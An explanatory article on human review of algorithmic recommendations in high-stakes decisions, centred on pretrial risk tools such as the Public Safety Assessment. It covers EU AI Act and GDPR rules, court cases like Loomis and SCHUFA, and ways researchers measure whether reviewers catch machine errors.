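# Human review of algorithmic recommendations in courts and other high-stakes professions

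## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a high-stakes decision?

A decision has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Judges, doctors, social workers and lenders increasingly make final decisions after reviewing a recommendation from a formula or an AI system. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, attribute the popularity of this arrangement to people wanting both the precision and efficiency of algorithms and a human who controls the decision and answers for it. The practice is already common in American criminal courts. The *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use pretrial assessment tools, cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used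 one to help decide whom to release before trial.

### A bail hearing, step by step

Risk assessment tools are formulas or models that turn facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in 2013. Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced it in 2017 at first appearance hearings, which take place soon after an arrest. At these hearings, a judge, whom the county calls a Commissioner, chooses between two main outcomes. With a signature bond, the arrested person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, the person must deposit money with the court to be released.

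Suppose the police have arrested a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), and he missed one court date last year. He has never served a jail sentence.

Before the hearing, court staff look him up in online records and fill in the PSA's nine factors: his age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven facts about his record. Race and gender are not among them. Each factor carries a fixed number of points toward three separate predictions, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full tables. This man's sheet looks like this:

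| Fact | Failure to appear in court | New criminal arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | score 4 of 6 | score 5 of 6 | no violence flag |

A fixed rule, the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), then turns the scores into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that Dane County used. The rule recommends cash bail for any case with a serious violent charge, an extradited defendant or a violence flag. For everyone else, it recommends a signature bond if the scores for failure to appear and new arrest are both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. The shoplifter has a 5,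 so the rule recommends cash bail. If he were 23, he would have two points fewer, his scores would be 4 and 4, and the rule would recommend a signature bond.

The scores are predictions, but local policy determines which recommendation follows from them. In New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the same scores of 4 and 5 lead to release without any payment, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week, unless one of the framework's special rules about charges applies. So a judge who disagrees with a recommendation may doubt the prediction, or may accept it and disagree with the county's response.

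The judge makes the final decision. In Dane County, the judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, along with a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes adds how long the defendant has lived in the area, whether he works and whether he has family nearby, and the prosecutor may add more about the arrest. Under state law, the judge is to consider ties to the community as well as the two main risks. According to Imai and colleagues, the judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A signature bond for the shoplifter would be an override, a final decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

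### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The bail hearing is one of several ways to combine a person and a machine, and the names for them are easy to confuse. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard terms. A human *in* the loop takes an active part in each run of the system, as the judge does. A human *on* the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. In a bail court, software would issue release orders while a judge watched for trouble. With the human *out of* the loop, the software would issue the orders with nobody watching. A human *in command* determines how the system works at a high level, possibly without handling individual cases.

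The phrase "in the loop" covers very different amounts of human input. Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by how often the person's answer can change the result. They borrow their categories from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, and treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program consults. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the process run or stop it. In an *endpoint action*, the machine does its work and then consults the person once, and the person's answer is the final output. In an *involved interaction*, the two go back and forth, with no limit fixed in advance. In their example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or keep asking questions and might eventually suggest taking the train instead.

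A judge with a PSA printout performs an endpoint action, as do most reviewers in the court studies. A writer who refines a text with a chatbot over many turns is in an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the passive role in trivial monitoring leaves people especially prone to fatigue, uncritical acceptance and a lack of courage to call a halt. That seems plausible, though their argument is conceptual rather than experimental.

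The *human oversight* that matters for the bail judge is a person's judgment when a system gives a particular recommendation. This is different from an institution's control over whether and how to use the system, which the Community Justice Council held in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the council decided in 2017 to adopt the tool and test it at the same time, by giving the judge its output in a random half of hearings.

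In June 2022, New Jersey passed a law requiring its pretrial staff to recommend no release for defendants who face certain firearms charges, and New Jersey Courts (2022) announced a revised framework about a month later. The law changed the recommendation for every defendant facing those charges, while a trial judge who overrides a recommendation doesn't change the ones later defendants get.

The tool's backers have also used this kind of control, with mixed success. In 2018 they replaced the DMF with a "Release Conditions Matrix", which matches scores to support and supervision for people whom the judge has already decided to release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop the older framework and to keep recommendations of detention or cash bail out of any matrix. Under that advice, the shoplifter's printout should not have mentioned cash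 bail. But the advice is not binding, and New Jersey's 2024 framework is still a DMF that includes "No Release Recommended".

### Why two predictors might beat one

The case for a reviewer rests on the idea that the person and the machine go wrong in different ways. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, give this idea a simple form. Let Y be the event that the court wants to predict, such as a missed court date. The machine's prediction is

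Ŷ_M = f(X)

where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, and f is the formula. The judge's prediction is

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

where g is whatever goes on in the judge's head. U is private information, meaning facts that the judge can observe and that the machine's inputs leave out; Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise: cues that are vivid but tell the judge little or nothing about Y, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

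In the shoplifter's case, the missed court date is part of X and adds two points to one score and one to another. If his lawyer explains that he was in hospital that day, the explanation is part of U and a good reason to discount those points. If he also slouches and mumbles, that is probably ε. The formula leaves out both the explanation and the demeanour and always treats identical records the same way, whereas the judge takes in both and may weigh the same record differently from day to day. Ideally, the judge would start from f(X) and depart from it only when U gives a reason to. The two together would then predict better than either alone.

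If every decision is either right or wrong and all errors are equally serious, a judge who reviews an algorithm's recommendations makes fewer errors than the algorithm alone only if more than half of the judge's overrides are right. This is because each override either corrects an error or replaces a right recommendation with a wrong one. A judge who overrides 300 of 1,000 recommendations and is right in 170 of those cases makes 40 fewer errors than the algorithm would have made alone. If the judge is right in only 130, the judge makes 40 more. Similarly, the recommendations improve on the judge's unaided decisions only if they change the judge's mind for the better more often than for the worse. A judge using an algorithm can therefore outperform one of the two working alone without outperforming the other.

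Nothing guarantees that it passes either. U and ε reach the judge in the same few minutes, through the same people, and nothing marks which is which. Judges may also leave much of the available information unused. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who works this way may give little weight to the hospital visit.

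The judge's attitude to the machine also affects the quality of the review. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which leads to over-reliance, or following wrong advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when following it would give better results, which leads to under-reliance, or rejecting right advice. A count of overrides alone cannot reveal either tendency, because a judge who follows 95% of recommendations may be careless or may have checked them all and found them sound.

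### Three questions that people often merge

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the human, and whether decisions improve when the human sees its advice. A tool can predict well but still do worse than judges. Even a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore its advice or override it in the wrong cases.

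The third question is the one that matters for a human in the loop, and it needs its own kind of study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares decisions on the same cases by the human alone, the machine alone, and the human with the machine's advice. It found no significant gain in accuracy from the PSA's advice in Dane County. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken the sequence of questions to the phases of a drug trial, which test basic safety first, then compare the drug with existing treatment, then measure its effect on patients at scale.

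Most of the tools that judges are asked to rely on are simple statistical formulas rather than modern machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that the opacity of machine learning may have deterred courts. The gains may also be small, since complex models do best with rich data such as images or text, and a criminal record can be summarized in a handful of numbers.

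Such tools make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a prediction of an event that would not have happened. In a bail case, it can mean cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A *false negative* is a failure to predict an event that does happen. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, doesn't distinguish between these errors. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time, even though it misses everyone who does. If Dane County had set its cutoff at 4 instead of 5, more people would have faced a recommendation of cash bail, with more false positives and fewer false negatives. Where to set the cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is, and that can't be determined from data.

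Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court, for example, has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, describing the results as typically good to excellent. At those values, the tools put roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error.

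In New Mexico, 12 of 13 judicial districts now use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two of them. Of the people with the lowest risk score for missing court, 90% appeared, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share with no new crime fell from 92% in the lowest-risk group for that outcome to about 60% in the highest. The tool did worse at predicting violence. The scores clearly help predict outcomes, but a judge who treated everyone in the top group for new crime as a future offender would have been wrong about six times in ten.

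These figures cover only people whom judges released, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affected how the PSA was developed. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the developers gathered 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

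The PSA's performance also varies from place to place. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found that people with different scores for failure to appear missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The researchers suspect that the PSA did not sort risk well there, in which case even a judge who used the scores perfectly would have gained little from them.

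## What do laws and courts expect of the human reviewer?

Laws and court rules give the human reviewer three jobs: to correct the machine's errors, to take responsibility for the decision, and to give the affected person a human decision-maker. In the shoplifter's case, the judge corrects an error by discounting the court date the shoplifter missed while in hospital. The judge takes responsibility by giving reasons that a higher court can examine. The judge is also a person whom the shoplifter's lawyer can try to persuade to release him.

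A rule requiring human review can serve one purpose and fail at another. If a judge approved every recommendation after a glance, the review would correct no errors, but the judge would still be accountable for the decisions and defendants would still face a human being.

### Correcting errors: the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 14 treats the reviewer mainly as someone who catches errors. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The provider, which supplies the system, must design it so that the deployer, the organisation that uses it, can assign people who are able to:

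- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, but the duty it imposes is modest. Reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on the machine, and awareness doesn't necessarily remove the tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with causes of the bias in design and context. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many files a clerk must get through in an afternoon. Article 26 requires deployers to pick reviewers with the necessary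 competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per case.

Article 14 sets a minimum amount of checking only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software that drafts judgments among its examples, but excludes transcription software and tools that anonymise rulings. Credit scoring has its own entry. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page puts scores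 that criminal courts use to predict reoffending under law enforcement. It is unclear whether a points sheet as simple as the PSA would count as an AI system, because the Act excludes software that only executes rules people wrote.

The Commission gives little weight to human review that comes after a tool has made its recommendation. A tool that recommends whether a claim is admissible stays high-risk even if court staff check the recommendation later. But a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems to miss can fall outside the high-risk rules, provided that it doesn't suggest answers. This distinction makes sense if the worry is automation bias, since the judge has worked through the case before seeing the second tool's output.

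These duties don't bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and have so far published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for what counts as adequate oversight. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market before the new date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply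 even without such changes.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, focuses more on giving people a human decision-maker. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

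Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A bank therefore cannot escape Article 22 merely by having a clerk confirm each of the computer's refusals.

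The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would owe them nothing under Article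 22.

So having a human at the end of the process isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The test is how strongly the outcome depends on the score. This is better than asking whether a person was present, but it still reveals little about the quality of the person's review. A loan officer who investigates every file and nearly always agrees with the score will produce much the same refusals as one who never opens the files. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* criticizes both laws more broadly for neglecting the qualitative side of human oversight.

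### The right to a human judge

Many authorities want a human to decide court cases from the start, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR often lets people ask for a human after a machine has decided. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts include the core principle that "effective access to a human judge is always guaranteed". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, derives the same demand from the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases* reports that she compares it to the right to counsel, which requires a human lawyer. Under *Recital 61* in the AI Act's preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

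One argument for such a right is that a program's output lacks the authority of a judgment, because the state appoints judges, not programs, to exercise its power over people. Another is that people should be heard. The shoplifter can tell a judge why he missed court, and the judge can ask a question that isn't on any form. Neither argument depends on judges being more accurate than machines, so data on error rates can't refute them.

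But the right to a human judge leads to more mistakes if the machine is more accurate. Suppose that a tool working alone would wrongly impose cash bail on 80 of 1,000 defendants, and that a judge reviewing its recommendations would wrongly impose it on 100. Having a human judge would then add 20 mistakes, and some defendants might prefer the machine. Public attitudes may also change. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, has said that people will probably come to accept decisions made by AI.

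*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) examines how the amount of work left to the human affects people's sense of fairness. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes an online experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of these three kinds of court. The researchers also varied whether the human judge, with or without an algorithm, conducted a thorough or a brief review.

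Participants rated decisions by the algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed fully among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals, who still saw the reviewed algorithm as somewhat less fair than a human judge. They may expect an algorithm's bias to survive review, though other explanations are possible.

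Chen and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A thorough review takes more of a judge's time than a quick signature but, on these results, brings no more public acceptance, so public opinion gives courts little reason to require thoroughness.

The participants may have valued the judge's power to reject the recommendation, which exists however briefly the judge looks at the file. If so, even a brief review gives people something they want. But it still doesn't catch errors, and someone whose own liberty is at stake may care more about that than a participant in an experiment does. Chen and colleagues measured how fair a procedure seems, not how often it gets the answer right.

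### Carrying responsibility: *Loomis* and the judge's own reasons

Wisconsin's Supreme Court addressed the judge's responsibility in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison.

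Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check the scores because the company kept its formula secret, that they rested on statistics about groups rather than on him, and that the formula took account of his sex. The court rejected the challenge but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat them as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also set out other factors that independently support the sentence.

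In addition, any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings. In substance, they tell the judge that:

- the formula is a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
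- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating
- the developers built it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing

The warnings are meant to help the judge catch errors, but they are hard to apply. A judge who learns that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether it has done so for the offender in the courtroom, or by how much.

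Requiring independent reasons gives an appeal court something to examine, but it doesn't establish that those reasons drove the decision. The trial judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but people can't always describe their own reasoning accurately. The bail judges whom Ebbesen and Konečni studied also believed they weighed many factors. *Loomis* concerns sentencing, so it doesn't directly govern bail hearings like those in Dane County, which is in the same state.

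### Rules that judges have made for themselves

Judges have recently begun to regulate their own use of AI, and most of these rules stress responsibility. On 9 October 2026 the senior judges of England and Wales published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes their approach as "cautious but positive". It commits them to using AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them, and AI must not determine the outcome of a case. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Legal Cheek). A central steering group, which includes the lead judge for AI, has sole charge of overseeing how the courts develop, test and deploy these tools. This adds institutional control, of the kind Dane County's Community Justice Council had,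 to the individual judge's review.

Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He took full personal responsibility for the text, and explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether the output was acceptable. English courts are also piloting AI for document summaries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). Birss's kind of check is much harder to apply to a summary of documents that the judge hasn't read. To verify it fully, the judge would have to read the documents, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

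Other courts have adopted similar principles. On 18 February 2026, the Philippine Supreme Court approved a framework under which AI may assist judges but not replace their judgment (Daily Tribune, 2026). The CJEU (2026) adopted a charter for its own use of AI in January 2026, which lists automation bias as a risk. There, the court is concerned more about the law as a whole than about individual mistakes. Judges who lean on AI might stop developing the case law, pay less attention to other legal systems, or let certain legal cultures dominate. A reviewer who checks one output at a time would probably miss these effects, because each draft could be acceptable on its own.

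Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, fears a "gradual drift" from standardised summaries and risk scores to standardised outcomes, rather than a dramatic takeover, The Justice Gap reports in *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. She believes judicial independence requires freedom from hidden influences that shape the answer before the judge has finished reasoning. If she is right, a judge's approval at the end comes too late, and it matters more which tools the court allows.

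UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025, with 15 principles that cover a system from design to use. In its 2024 survey of people who work in judicial systems, 44% had used AI tools in their work, but only 9% had received any training or information about them, according to HackerNoon. Rules that make judges responsible for every output depend on judges knowing how these tools fail.

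### Blame without control

Holding the reviewer responsible can also shield everyone else from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) quotes her point that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame for a failure. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light in the control room had misled them into thinking that an open valve was closed.

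Rules that make the reviewer "fully accountable" can put the blame on someone who has little control over the tool. A judge in England will answer for a faulty AI summary in a judgment, but the judge didn't build the tool, may not have chosen it and can't inspect how it works. The supplier and the officials who bought the tool have less reason to fix it if people blame the judge.

Still, Elish's argument seems to fit judges less well than it fits many other reviewers. Nobody forces the Dane County judge to follow the PSA, and a judge who distrusts a summary can usually go back to the documents. A junior caseworker also has the formal power to override a score but is much less free to use it in practice, because they may have no time to look further and may fear trouble if the score later turns out to be right.

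### Twelve assumptions and how to test them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published its report on oversight in September 2025 as *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It defines "effective" oversight as human involvement that has a real, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, a rule that merely puts a person in the loop has not yet achieved anything. The report lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed, and Ben Green's survey of government oversight policies had raised similar doubts. The EDPS doesn't sort its list by whether evidence could settle each point, but for most of them it could:

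| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The system will work under the conditions its designers expected | Compare live cases with the data used to build it |
| It will hand unusual cases to a human | Feed it unusual cases and count the handovers |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Show reviewers the output in a random half of cases |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises | Mostly a matter of definition, though reliance on the output is measurable |
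| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Read the rules, and see what happens to staff who override |
| Human and machine work better together | Compare the human alone, the machine alone and the two combined |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Inspect the software and try it |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Add explanations at random and compare the errors caught |
| Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch |
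| Reviewers know what to do | Examine their training and question them |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Measure their performance under a normal workload |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions, such as wanting to prevent harm | Hard to observe; behaviour gives only indirect evidence |

The EDPS calls the assumption flawed because institutions shouldn't take it for granted, though it may sometimes be true. In Dane County, for example, the PSA's advice did not significantly improve accuracy, but a different tool or court might produce a different result.

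One of the EDPS's examples is good evidence that oversight can exist without authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. HART, a tool that police in Durham used to predict reoffending, is a weaker example. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers with the final say frequently followed its recommendations, but frequent agreement alone doesn't show that the officers failed to check the recommendations.

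*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the methods regulators can use under Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. With a checklist, a regulator can confirm that a lender's software has an override button and that its staff have attended a course on automation bias. To learn whether the staff reject the wrong scores and keep the right ones, the regulator would have to test them on cases with known answers or establish the right decisions some other way.

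## How can researchers tell whether a reviewer caught an error?

Any court or bank that keeps records can count how often its reviewers accept or override the algorithm's recommendations. These counts don't measure whether the oversight works, because they leave out whether the recommendations were correct.

A hypothetical tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. Ruth reviews them and overrides 100, fixing 20 errors but changing 80 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 900 + 20 − 80 = 840 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Omar reviews the same recommendations and also overrides 100, but he fixes 80 errors and changes only 20 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 96%. Both reviewers agree with the tool 90% of the time, so an auditor couldn't distinguish them by agreement rate alone.

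Ruth finds the tool's errors twice as often as she would by chance. If she had picked her 100 cases at random, they would have included about 10 of the tool's errors and 90 of its correct answers, and accuracy would have been 82%. Her review still makes the decisions worse, because the tool makes few errors and she mistakes too many of its correct answers for errors.

### When an override helps

Only a fifth of Ruth's overrides are right, well short of the half that she needs to break even. In general, if a reviewer makes *k* overrides and a share *q* of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by

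kq − k(1 − q) = k(2q − 1)

A reviewer breaks even when *q* is 50%, however accurate the tool is, but that level is harder to reach with a more accurate tool. Overrides chosen at random are right as often as the tool is wrong, which is 10% of the time for Ruth's tool and 2% of the time for a tool that is 98% accurate. A reviewer of the more accurate tool therefore breaks even only if their overrides are right 25 times as often as random ones.

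The 50% rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues relax this by setting the cost of a false negative at 1 and writing ℓ for the cost of a false positive. The pass mark then depends on the direction of the override:

| Override | If it is right | If it is wrong | It helps on average if the share right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge gives a signature bond | Removes a false positive, saving ℓ | Adds a false negative, costing 1 | 1 / (1 + ℓ) |
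| Tool recommends a signature bond, judge imposes cash bail | Removes a false negative, saving 1 | Adds a false positive, costing ℓ | ℓ / (1 + ℓ) |

If ℓ is 1, both pass marks are one half. Suppose instead that a county considers a new crime five times as bad as needless cash bail, so that ℓ is 0.2. A harsh override does more good than harm on average if its chance of being right is above one in six, while a lenient override needs a chance above five in six. Count each new crime as one unit of harm. If all of Ruth's overrides were harsh, her 20 fixes would prevent 20 units and her 80 mistakes would cause 16. She would do slightly more good than harm by the county's standards, even though she lowers accuracy by six points. If all her overrides were lenient, she would prevent 4 units and cause 80.

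Data can't determine ℓ, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the values of ℓ for which the evidence favours giving the judge a recommendation. A county can then check whether its own weighting of the harms falls in that range.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who run experiments know the right answers because they choose the cases. Most use a two-step procedure in which the participant answers alone, then sees the machine's advice and may change the answer. This lets them separate people who followed the advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on reliance on AI, uses a "switch fraction" for this purpose, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the machine's answer. But a switch to wrong advice raises this figure as much as a switch to right advice.

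Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that splits the disagreements according to who was right:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person adopts the machine's advice, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong.

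A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Imagine 200 disagreements in which the machine is right 150 times and the person 50 times. A reviewer who always defers to the machine gets 150 correct answers, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. A more selective reviewer might adopt the right advice in 110 of the 150 cases and resist the wrong advice in 40 of the 50, which also gives 150 correct answers but scores of 73% and 80%. Researchers who measured only accuracy would miss this difference. It could matter a good deal if a software update made the machine worse, because the selective reviewer would probably catch many of the new errors, while the one who always defers would catch none.

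Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used both measures to study 46 physicians. They note that automation bias would appear as high relative AI reliance and near-zero relative self-reliance.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the machine start with the same wrong answer, such as when a judge and a tool both give too much weight to an old missed court date. An older approach includes these cases because it counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, but it also treats mistakes the person would have made alone as the result of the machine's influence.

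Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Twenty used the two-step procedure, and ten reported relative AI reliance. They also argue that asking people how much they trust a system can't replace observing what they do with its advice, because someone can report high trust simply because the system agrees with them. The measures are sound, but researchers have so far applied them mostly to laypeople, such as online crowd workers, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies. Seven studies simulated the AI.

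### Why courts have no answer key

These measures are hard to use in a bail court. The judge gets the algorithm's recommendation along with the rest of the file, so nobody records what the judge would have decided without it. The selective labels problem is a more serious obstacle.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, gave this problem its name. In Dane County, researchers can't observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Some defendants pay their cash bail and go home, but they have money at stake, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without it.

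As a result, researchers can check only some overrides. If the tool recommends cash bail for the shoplifter and the judge gives him a signature bond, the court will find out whether he returns. If the tool recommends a signature bond and the judge imposes cash bail, the court can't find out whether he would have returned on a signature bond. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same imbalance at a company that made very small loans. He could look up whether borrowers had repaid loans that the software would have refused, but he had no repayment record to check when loan officers had refused loans that the software would have made.

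Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because judges use information that researchers don't see. Suppose that 100 men share the shoplifter's record, and the judge releases the 60 who have a good explanation for their missed court dates. If 12 of those 60 miss court again, their rate is 20%, but the 40 who had no explanation might have missed court much more often. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden differences leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between the judge's decision and the outcome. Without that assumption, it gets a range of possible answers.

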